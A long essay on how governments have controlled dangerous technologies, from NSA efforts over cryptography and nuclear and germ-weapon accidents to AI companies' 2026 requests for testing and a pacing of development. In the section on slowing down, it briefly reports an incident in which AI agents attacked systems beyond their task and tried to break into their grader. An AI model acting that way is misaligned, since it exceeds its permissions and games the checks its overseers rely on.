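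In the early 1970s the US government already controlled cryptography, the science of codes, because hardly anyone else worked on it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford ended that control in 1976 with a method that lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap. They had used no classified material, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and makes the government's codes, "regarded the technique as classified," according to an internal agency history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

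In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers, and warned that publishing on encryption might break the laws on arms exports. Reporters at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The letter was probably his own idea, though Vermeer describes it as a notice from the agency. Meyer wrote it on Admiral Bobby Inman's first day as NSA director, and Inman was as surprised as anyone by the uproar.

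Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was probably legal and that the university would defend him, but that if a court found him guilty, "we can't go to jail for you". Hellman was due to speak at a conference at Cornell in October with two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. The lawyer thought a long court case would be harder on students than on a tenured professor, so Hellman gave their papers while they stood beside him on stage, and nobody prosecuted them.

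In 1978 the US government imposed patent secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors in Seattle. Unlike Szilard, who had wanted his patent kept secret, these inventors went to the press, and officials lifted both orders within months.

Inman visited the Californian researchers and learned that they were trying to protect commercial computers, a problem his agency had not yet noticed. He asked an internal panel what to do, and it gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or persuade researchers to cooperate. He first sought a law similar to the Atomic Energy Act that would have given cryptography something like the automatic secrecy of nuclear data. The NSA's history calls the proposal "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to free American business from Pentagon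 restrictions, the Carter administration was wary of limiting academic freedom, and constitutional free speech protections would have made such a law hard to enforce.

That left the NSA with persuasion. From 1979 it held talks with the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the research, and the American Council on Education. By about 1981 they had agreed on a voluntary system in which researchers sent papers to the NSA before publication and the agency could request changes but not order them. Vermeer credits this consensus for the policy's early success. According to Inman, the system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because too many people needed encryption.

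The NSA did better where it already had influence. It reviewed applications for government research grants, though it missed the one that led to RSA, the system that later protected most encrypted internet traffic. It also influenced the national encryption standard of the 1970s, which banks and companies used. The agency wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the code was 2⁸ = 256 times easier to break by trying every key than it would have been with 64 bits. In 1979 Inman publicly denied any tampering, but the declassified documents contradict him.

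For two decades the government also restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. This gave it power over companies that wanted to sell products abroad, but little over people who could read about encryption in journals. Vermeer concludes that the policy probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but that determined users got it anyway, American firms lost sales, and weak "export-grade" codes left security holes that engineers were still finding in 2023. The government lifted most of the restrictions around 2000.

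Public cryptography needed no factory, so no one had to ask the state for money on the scale the bomb required, and anyone could copy a method once it was in print. It also had customers outside government, and newspapers supported the researchers. The NSA's attitude later softened, and Bomgardner records in *Non-Secret Encryption* that its Hall of Honor admitted Diffie in 2020. But the dispute outlasted the export limits, and Vermeer lists later government attempts to plant backdoors in encryption standards, so that someone who knew of them could read the traffic.

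### Counting the technologies

Six of the nine best-known cases, from Einstein's letter to Teller's X-ray laser, ended in a state-run project or a legal monopoly. Leicht's *Locked Down* argues from similar examples that states have kept their monopoly on force by absorbing each powerful technology, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers. But these examples include only technologies that states did absorb, so they can't be used to estimate how often states do so.

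A better estimate requires a list of technologies that someone compiled without looking for takeovers. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled such a list of important technologies developed between 1886 and 2023, and a later study used it to estimate the chance that the US government will control the first AGI. The list covers technologies with uses across the whole economy, ambitious goals that a scientific field set out to reach, and inventions with both civilian and military uses. The study counts a technology as government-controlled once the government makes half of the important decisions, the same threshold it uses for a government-run AGI project.

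By that measure, the government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 technologies, or 28 per cent. The counts include fractions because some inventions had several developers; the electronic computer, for example, counts as one-third government-controlled. The study then split the list by period and by cost, treating a project as costly if its cost, as a share of the economy, was equivalent to more than $1 billion today.

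The last column below, which is not in the study, shows how much each rate could vary by chance alone. It uses a standard formula, the Wilson interval, to give a range that should contain the true rate 95 per cent of the time.

| Technologies | Under US government control | Total | Rate | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% | 15–47% |
| War or cold war | 5.37 | 15.5 | 35% | 16–59% |
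| Peacetime | 2.33 | 12 | 19% | 6–48% |
| Costly | 3 | 8 | 38% | 14–69% |
| Cheaper | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% | 10–46% |

For a rate p from n cases the range is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The government controlled three of the eight costly projects, so p = 3/8 = 0.375, n = 8 and z²/n = 0.48. The middle of the range is (0.375 + 0.24) ÷ 1.48 = 0.416, the distance to either end is 0.413 ÷ 1.48 = 0.279, and the range runs from 14 to 69 per cent. If the government had controlled one project fewer, the rate would be 25 per cent, almost the same as for cheap technologies, and if it had controlled one more, the rate would be 50 per cent.

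Since AGI will probably be expensive, the study also gives a figure in which each costly project counts three times:

- weighted total: 3 × 8 + 19.5 = 43.5
- weighted number under government control: 3 × 3 + 4.7 = 13.7
- weighted rate: 13.7 ÷ 43.5 = 31 per cent

The weight of three is a guess, as the study states, but the choice makes little difference. A weight of one gives 28 per cent, a weight of ten gives 35, and no weight can raise the result above 38 per cent, the figure for costly projects alone. The small number of cases adds far more uncertainty than the weighting does.

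The gap between war and peace is no more reliable. A difference of 15 percentage points could easily arise by chance in groups this size. The war years are also roughly 1914 to 1991, so anything else that set that period apart could explain the gap. War is still the most plausible cause, since many of the wartime projects had an obvious military purpose. The study's illustrative forecast is 30 per cent if the United States and China are in a cold war for the next ten years, and 20 per cent if they are at peace.

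### What the numbers leave out

A critic of the study pointed out that it gives the aeroplane a zero for government control, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all built planes for the US government during the Second World War. It also gives a zero to the decoding of the human genome, which the government started, largely funded and directed. The study's defence is that the score applies to the inventor, and the Wright brothers did not work for the government. The critic replied that by this logic the state could never control AI, because researchers invented neural networks decades ago with little government involvement.

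The critic's argument is stronger. AGI is likely to come from an enormous industrial effort, which makes wartime aircraft production a closer parallel than the Wright brothers' glider experiments. The best reply is that nobody knows which step in AI development will be decisive, so it is reasonable to include a mixture of early and late stages. Scoring the genome as government-controlled raises the overall rate from 28 to 32 per cent, and scoring the aeroplane that way too raises it to 35. The genome project cost about $5 billion in today's money, so it is probably one of the eight costly cases. If so, changing its score would raise the number of government-controlled cases in that group from three to four.

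The list is also somewhat arbitrary. One entry covers all of nanotechnology and another covers a single technique for altering which hosts a virus can infect, but the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35 fighter are missing. It includes only successes, so it would leave out state programmes that produced nothing usable, such as the X-ray laser. A government programme to build AGI might also fail, and the list gives no estimate of how often state programmes do.

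The study also estimates that contractors completed only 22 per cent of the government-controlled technologies, which suggests that the state usually does the final work itself. This estimate has a similar weakness, because it counts the Manhattan Project's staff as government employees although the University of California ran Los Alamos under contract. Counting the bomb as a contractor's work would raise the share to about 35 per cent. Contracts would probably matter even more with AI, because the companies already have the researchers and the machines.

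More importantly for the role of scientists, the data show whether a government controlled a technology, but not why. A technology counts as government-controlled whether a physicist asked for the programme, a general ordered it, or an agency paid for a laboratory's work. Measuring how often advocacy succeeds would require a list of requests, including those that officials ignored. Such a list would be hard to compile because ignored letters seldom survive. Historians read Szilard's patent and Maslov's 1941 letter closely because nuclear programmes came later, and would take little interest in a similar proposal for a technology that never worked. Advocacy therefore very probably succeeds less often than the famous cases suggest, but nobody can say by how much.

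### Who has influence as a technology matures

Leung tries to explain the pattern instead of counting cases. Her model has three actors, the state, firms and researchers, each with its own goals, resources and constraints. It follows them through three phases in the life of a technology that matters to both the economy and national security. The technology first emerges, then spreads as companies sell it, and finally becomes established while the actors fight over control. The state relies on firms for the best products, and both pay for research. Firms and researchers clash with the state when it tries to stop them from passing knowledge to foreign rivals.

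Leung tests her argument on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States. The scientists' successes at Asilomar and against the NSA both began in her first phase, which she dates to 1953–79 for biotechnology and 1970–80 for cryptography. By the time the government gave up its limits on encryption exports, it faced opposition from academics and from companies that were losing sales. For AI, Leung dates the second phase from 2013. When she predicted that researchers would lose influence to the state, employees of AI companies were protesting against military contracts. She also expected firms to come under pressure to serve national defence, and the state to rely on tools such as export restrictions.

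Vermeer has been right so far about the state and the firms. Washington had already restricted exports of advanced AI chips when she wrote in 2024, and The Cairo Review describes a confrontation between the Department of War and Anthropic in early 2026 over the military use of AI. As she expected, some firms sell to the state with little friction.

Her prediction about researchers is harder to judge. In 1977 officials worried about Hellman and his students, who could publish whatever they liked. In 2026 the government was dealing with companies, which own the models and decide what their staff may release. Researchers as a group seem to have lost influence. But several AI companies have founders or chief executives who were researchers themselves, and they are hard to place in a model that separates firms from researchers. They may have more access to government than Hellman had, but they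 also have shareholders to consider.

Vermeer's cases include nuclear weapons, which Leung's do not, as well as encryption, genetic engineering and the internet. The US government funded the internet from the start and deliberately handed it to private operators in 1995. Vermeer argues that international control on the nuclear model might suit AI that could do great harm, costs a lot to build and depends on equipment that officials can monitor. He thinks the looser methods used to govern genetic engineering would suit AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, and he warns against repeating the policy on encryption.

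Frontier AI fits more than one of these descriptions. Training the largest models takes huge data centres, which a government can find, count and cut off from chips or electricity. But a finished model is a set of files, and once someone has copied them, the state has little more control over them than it had over Hellman's papers.

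## Accidents, secrecy and the power to stop in state programmes

A government that takes over a dangerous technology also becomes responsible for protecting people from it, and weapons programmes have usually handled that responsibility in secret. The American, British and Soviet programmes all exposed their own people to radiation or disease, and officials hid some of the worst cases for more than thirty years. Yet the American government ran reactors at sea for decades without a reactor accident, and gave up germ weapons on one president's order.

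### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause another, the reaction would spread around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton at his holiday home in Michigan, where they concluded that they needed more experiments to rule it out.

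Hans Bethe estimated that the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was very low, and the work went on. Nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first test in July 1945.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report the following year. Fusion adds energy to hot air, while electrons lose energy by emitting X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The report compared the two rates:

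safety factor = energy lost to radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

The reaction can spread only if this factor falls below 1. Where the three did not know a number, they used the most dangerous value they thought possible. In one version they ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart and assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that met would fuse. Even then, the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell to about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees.

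That margin looks thin, but no bomb could have heated enough air that far. The reaction would need a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, and heating it to 100 billion degrees would take about 7.5 × 10³² MeV (a unit of energy that physicists use for nuclei). A kilogram of uranium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if all of it fissions, so the bomb would have to burn

7.5 × 10³² ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 1.5 × 10⁶ kilograms,

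or 1,500 tonnes. The first bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

The three still wanted better measurements, and in the early 1950s Oak Ridge built an accelerator that could make them. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who used it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the measurements mattered. The experiments showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed.

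According to the writer Pearl Buck, Compton later said that he would have stopped the test if the risk of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. The objection is convincing, because the 1946 report compares amounts of energy and contains no probabilities. If Compton did set a limit, he set it for everyone on Earth, and Daniel Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists ever put the question to civilian leaders.

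One outsider, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning expert on high pressures, wrote to Bethe before the underwater test of 1946 that the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". His letter reached General Groves but apparently changed nothing. The physicists had the right answer, and assuming the worst was a good way to reach it. But they were checking their own work, and the measurements came years after the test.

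### Castle Bravo

Assuming the worst about each number does not help if the calculation leaves out a reaction. Los Alamos made that mistake with the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Bikini Atoll, in the Marshall Islands, on 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test. The bomb's fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, which needed no refrigeration and so suited a bomb that an aircraft could carry. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits and releases tritium, which fuses with the deuterium.

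Only 40 per cent of the lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, and *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that the model used to predict the yield left it out. But the very fast neutrons from fusion split lithium-7 too, releasing tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause more reactions. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that the designers had expected a yield of five or six megatons. The actual yield was 15. The designers were also in a hurry after the Soviet test of August 1953.

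In the official history, *Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) call Castle Bravo the only American nuclear test that caused prompt harm to civilians. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. The task force evacuated three atolls, and about 665 islanders received too much radiation. Both men worked for institutions that build or manage nuclear weapons. They note that the task force kept thorough records partly to protect the government from legal claims.

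The yield was only part of the cause. High winds carried the fallout towards inhabited atolls, and nobody had evacuated the islanders, although the Navy had evacuated Rongelap in 1946 before much smaller tests. On 11 March the AEC announced that some residents had received radiation but that there were "no burns". Many of them developed burns soon afterwards. Then a Japanese fishing boat, the Fortunate Dragon, came home with 23 sick men, one of whom died that September. Without the boat, the government might have kept the accident quiet for much longer. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) traces worldwide pressure for a test ban to the accident.

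### The Windscale fire

Britain had to make its own plutonium after a 1946 American law ended cooperation. Hampshire (2022) recounts in *The story of the Windscale Piles* that the government lacked a large enough site for the kind of reactor it first considered, so it built two reactors on the Cumbrian coast that each blew air through a graphite core and out of a tall chimney. Late in construction, the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on putting filters at the top of the chimneys, which colleagues mocked as an expensive folly.

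Neutrons knock the atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy that operators must release by heating the core from time to time. The core caught fire during one of these heatings, in the week of 7 October 1957. It burned for 16 hours before the staff put it out, and the filters caught part of the radioactive material. The reactor was also making tritium for Britain's hydrogen bomb. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the historian Lorna Arnold, who studied the secret papers after their release, could not say whether a uranium cartridge or a tritium one had failed first.

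The main danger was iodine-131, which falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's thyroid glands. McNally, Wakeford and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, put the release at 1,800 terabecquerels, a measure of how many atoms decay each second. Officials banned local milk for about six weeks and poured some three million litres down the drains to keep every child's thyroid dose below 200 milligrays. The highest dose they measured was 160, though some untested children may have received up to 360.

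*Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* says that an inquiry under William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's atomic bomb, interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October, about two weeks after the fire. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published a simplified version, and the original stayed secret until 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reports that he had ordered a rewrite and that officials tried to recall every copy, although an American team was told the inquiry's findings. A spokesman for the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale, said the main concern had been how full disclosure would look to the Americans. Britain was then trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States, and succeeded in 1958.

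In Parliament, an MP asked for a completely independent committee to investigate any future accident. Macmillan replied that all the real experts were "in one way or another, employed under the Atomic Energy Authority" (Hansard, 1957). He gave the follow-up work to Alexander Fleck, the chairman of ICI, who had general scientific knowledge but no expertise in reactors. Macmillan was probably right about the experts, and any state monopoly creates the same problem by employing the people qualified to investigate it.

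Macmillan also told the House that there was "no evidence" of significant harm to anyone. Four weeks after the fire, it was too early to know whether there would be any, but later research has mostly failed to find it. McNally and colleagues traced people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958 and looked for thyroid cancer up to 2020. They found five cases in the two more contaminated areas, compared with about seven expected from the rate in the rest of the county. The groups are small, with only 643 births in the worst area, so the study cannot rule out a few extra cases. An earlier, tentative estimate was that the fire might eventually cause about 60 thyroid cancers in all.

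### Releases the public never heard about

Between 1944 and 1947, the American plutonium factory at Hanford, in Washington State, released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air in ordinary operation, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), a presidential panel that reported in 1995. This was about 25,000 terabecquerels, or fourteen times as much as the Windscale fire later released.

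Hanford's managers knew that iodine was a danger but put production first. When the contractor, du Pont, proposed a practice evacuation during the war, Groves refused because it would ruin the project's security. In 1946 security agents took a Hanford biologist, disguised as an Agriculture Department expert, round local farms so that he could secretly measure iodine in the animals' thyroids.

After the AEC took over in 1947, a review panel decided that the risks of wartime were "no longer appropriate". By 1949, cooling the fuel for longer and adding new filters had cut daily iodine emissions to about a thousandth of their wartime peak. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium factories from the air, but Hanford's emissions were now so low that its flights near the plant lost the trail within two miles.

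On the night of 2–3 December 1949, the plant deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) reports that the operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 or more, and left the gas scrubbers off. They expected to release almost 4,060 curies of iodine but recorded about 7,800, and a later recalculation put the release at 11,000. The weather was poor and the cloud stayed near the ground. Iodine in some animals' thyroids reached 80 times the permitted level.

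Nobody warned the people living nearby, and the release stayed secret until 1986. Two of the contractor's officials later disagreed about whether the contractor or the Air Force had judged the weather good enough. Herbert Parker, who managed Hanford, thought the risk negligible but wrote that his safety staff would resist doing it again. Scientists did not yet know that milk was the main route by which iodine reached children. ACHRE found that the health effects were probably quite limited. It also found no mention of the experiment in the Air Force's secret histories of its atomic intelligence work.

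Mayak, in the southern Urals, was the Soviet equivalent of Hanford. It discharged waste into the Techa river, and 41 villages with 23,500 people lay downstream in 1950, according to *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*. In September 1957, less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, a tank of liquid waste at Mayak exploded because its cooling had failed. The accident is known as the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* puts the release at about 740,000 terabecquerels, though according to other accounts about nine-tenths of that fell close to the tank. The figure is not directly comparable with Windscale's because most of the release was not iodine.

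The cloud left a contaminated strip about 300 kilometres long. People in the worst villages left within ten days, but by then they had received an external dose of 650 to 1,300 milligrays, enough to make some people ill. Others waited up to 250 days. The authorities moved about 10,000 people in all. IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* notes that the Soviet Union did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev had described it in a British magazine in 1976. After the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called his story rubbish, Medvedev reconstructed the accident from Soviet papers on radioactive fish and plants.

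In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, another city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned against American germ weapons, at first thought the meat story plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed he took a team to the city, and in 1994 he, Jeanne Guillemin and colleagues published their findings in *Science*. At least 66 people had died. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military microbiology plant, and farm animals had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team estimated that the plant had released less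 than a gram of spores. Tainted meat could not explain this pattern, so the study settled where the anthrax came from, though it could not show what had failed inside the plant. By then Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local party chief in 1979, had admitted that the military was responsible.

### Nixon ends a weapons programme

The United States had made germ weapons since the Second World War, and by 1969 the Army had factories, stockpiles and a staff of specialists. That May, President Richard Nixon's government began its first full review of the programme in about fifteen years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making the weapons, while the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Nixon's scientific advisers wanted to give them up. Meselson told Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who was now Nixon's national security adviser, that germ weapons added little for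 a country with nuclear weapons but could give poor countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, even in retaliation, and would destroy its stocks. The Army destroyed them over the next few years.

A private industry could hardly have stopped like this. The government owned the whole programme, so one decision bound everyone in it, and no shareholders or competitors could carry on the work. The weapon was also easy to give up, because generals doubted its value and the nuclear arsenal remained. In 1944, when the evidence of a German bomb project disappeared, the same government could have stopped its own atomic bomb project but did not consider doing so.

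Nixon's order had two weaknesses. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison despite a presidential instruction to destroy it. The Soviet leadership also approved a much larger programme two years after Nixon's announcement.

### Reactors at sea and locks on bombs

The US Navy's reactor programme is the best evidence that a state can run a dangerous technology safely for a long time. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from 1949 until 1982, and its first submarine, the *Nautilus*, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. By the Navy's count, its ships have since covered more than 150 million miles without a reactor accident.

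Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, which gave him authority over design, construction, training and operation. He personally interviewed the officers who would run the reactors, and private companies built the equipment to his specifications. When something failed, he could not blame another department. President Reagan preserved the arrangement in 1982 and gave each later director an eight-year term.

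The Navy's reactor safety record depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing all 129 men aboard. Investigators thought a pipe had probably burst, and that the reactor had then shut down automatically and left the crew without the power to climb. The Navy later changed its reactor restart procedure and set up a separate safety programme for hulls and pipes.

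Other military reactors did much worse. The three operators of a small US Army reactor in Idaho died in January 1961 after one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand. That July the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its reactor coolant at sea, and eight of the men who improvised a repair died within weeks. All three programmes were state-owned, so state ownership can't explain why the US Navy did better.

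Outsiders also prompted the United States to put locks on its nuclear weapons. In late 1960 members of Congress visited bases in Europe and found allied aircraft carrying American bombs, with very little to stop an ally from using them. Scientists from the weapons laboratories developed a coded lock, the permissive action link, and in June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered it for weapons in Europe. Many officers disliked the locks because they might fail in a war. The Navy kept them off its submarine missiles for another three decades.

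### What went with good results

The table compares the five releases with the Navy's programme.

| Case | Independent check beforehand | When the government told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford, 1949 | None | After 37 years |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | None outside the test programme | After 10 days, with false reassurance |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | None | After 32 years |
| Windscale, 1957 | None outside the Authority | The fire at once, the full inquiry after 30 years |
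| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | None | After 13 years |
| Navy reactors | Civilian AEC and its safety advisers | Yearly radiation reports, though many details are secret |

Outside review is the clearest difference between the good results and the bad ones. The AEC's panel cut Hanford's emissions, Congress noticed the unguarded bombs, and Nixon heard from people with no stake in the programme. Publication also matters, because engineers elsewhere cannot learn from an accident they have not heard of. Windscale's staff could not have learned from Kyshtym by October 1957, but the Soviet Union kept the facts from its own doctors and farmers for decades.

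A single accountable head is a more doubtful condition. Groves and Lavrenti Beria both fitted that description, and Groves refused the evacuation drill. Rickover differed because he was responsible for the reactors' safety for the rest of his career, while they were responsible for delivering bombs by a deadline.

Nixon faced no race when he decided to stop, since he had concluded that the country lost nothing by it. Rivalry with the Soviet Union pushed the Hanford experiment and Castle Bravo forward, but the Navy was in the same race and kept its standards. Haste seems to do the most harm when nobody has the authority to slow the work.

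### Would private owners have done better?

Few private companies have handled anything as dangerous as a plutonium factory, so there is no fair sample to compare with these cases. The nearest comparisons give mixed evidence. In 1984 a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked poison gas that killed several thousand people, far more than are known to have died in any of the accidents above. The company had let safety equipment fall out of use, and the state's inspectors had not stopped it.

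At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a privately owned power reactor partly melted in March 1979, a few days before the anthrax release. Regulators had required a sealed building around the reactor, which the military reactors at Hanford and Windscale lacked, so only around 15 to 20 curies of iodine escaped, a tiny fraction of what Hanford deliberately released in one night. Within seven months, a presidential commission published its criticisms of both the company and the regulator. The power companies then set up a body to inspect one another's plants and chose Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of the *Nautilus*, as its first president.

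## What AI developers have asked of governments, and how governments have answered

Some AI developers have asked governments to require outside inspectors, and lately to help them slow down. American power companies began inspecting one another's nuclear plants only after a reactor had partly melted, but these developers made their requests before any accident on that scale. Hardly any have asked for a government-run AGI project. Officials in Washington have granted some requests, ignored others, and several times taken more control than the companies wanted.

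### Asking for rules

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It was even less specific than Einstein's letter, because it did not ask anyone to do anything. Two weeks earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a concrete proposal to a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences, but Congress did not create one.

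Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has set out his changing requests to governments in long essays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he writes that the company at first asked only for transparency, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take and a detailed law might have aimed at the wrong ones. Anthropic supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

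By June he thought the dangers were plain. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks had alarmed security experts. He now wanted to regulate AI the way the United States regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that failed.

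Amodei added that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, and might then need harsher rules, which he did not describe. He apparently does not want a state monopoly like the one created by the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, though the nuclear comparison could suggest it, because he also wrote that AI may soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

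OpenAI published its own policy ideas in April 2026. Sam Altman compared the scale of what was needed to the New Deal, and critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism" (Goldman 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*).

### Asking for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This went further than asking for tests of finished models, because it concerned how fast companies should develop new ones.

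Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons why he had changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The incident is named after the developer and a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

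He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic promised to do this at once and wanted governments to require it of its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support, since competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

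In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into five principles for a federal law, though he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The newest idea was a compulsory wait before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to set this wait at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

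The gap between 14 days and 60 can be read in two ways. If no company can slow down much unless its rivals do too, only a law can solve the problem, and Anthropic is doing what it can. A sceptic would answer that 14 days does a company very little harm. Six weeks does more, since Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### A state project, forecast but hardly requested

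In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay predicting that by 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether the United States needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that Washington would commit fully to the effort. He thought no start-up could be trusted with the technology. He was mainly forecasting government involvement, though he approved of it, and he no longer worked at a company that the government might absorb.

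Altman came closer to a request, but hedged heavily. In a question session on X on the weekend of 28 February 2026, he said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that he thought such a project unlikely "on the current trajectory" and wanted a close partnership between governments and companies instead. In the same session, a developer asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the military an AGI if it built one. Katherine Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said no, because "we control which models we deploy".

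The leaders of the main AI laboratories have asked governments for testing, inspectors and help in slowing down, but none has campaigned for the government to take over. Bhabha and Teller wanted the state to build new technology, whereas the AI companies can already build theirs and would lose their business to a state project.

### Washington's first answers

The request for a government AGI project came from a congressional advisory body rather than from AI developers. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, using long-term contracts with AI and data-centre companies. The Commission gave no budget or schedule, whereas Roosevelt had both when he agreed to enlarge the uranium work in October 1941. Congress did not start the programme.

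President Donald Trump's administration liked the comparison to the Manhattan Project but used it for a different purpose. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called winning the AI race a national security imperative. That November, Trump ordered the Department of Energy, which inherited the nuclear laboratories from the Atomic Energy Commission, to begin the Genesis Mission. The order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission joins the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. The government runs the project, but its purpose is to use AI in science, and companies still develop the frontier models.

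### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, fell out with Anthropic over a contract because the company wanted guarantees that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the president can make businesses accept government contracts for critical goods. Slashdot quotes *Fortune*'s speculation that invoking the act would have been "a sort of soft nationalization".

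The department then did nearly the opposite and blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours, and *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman conceded the "optics don't look good". The department's two measures contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic's models as indispensable and the second as unsafe to rely on. They make more sense as ways of putting pressure on a supplier that had set conditions.

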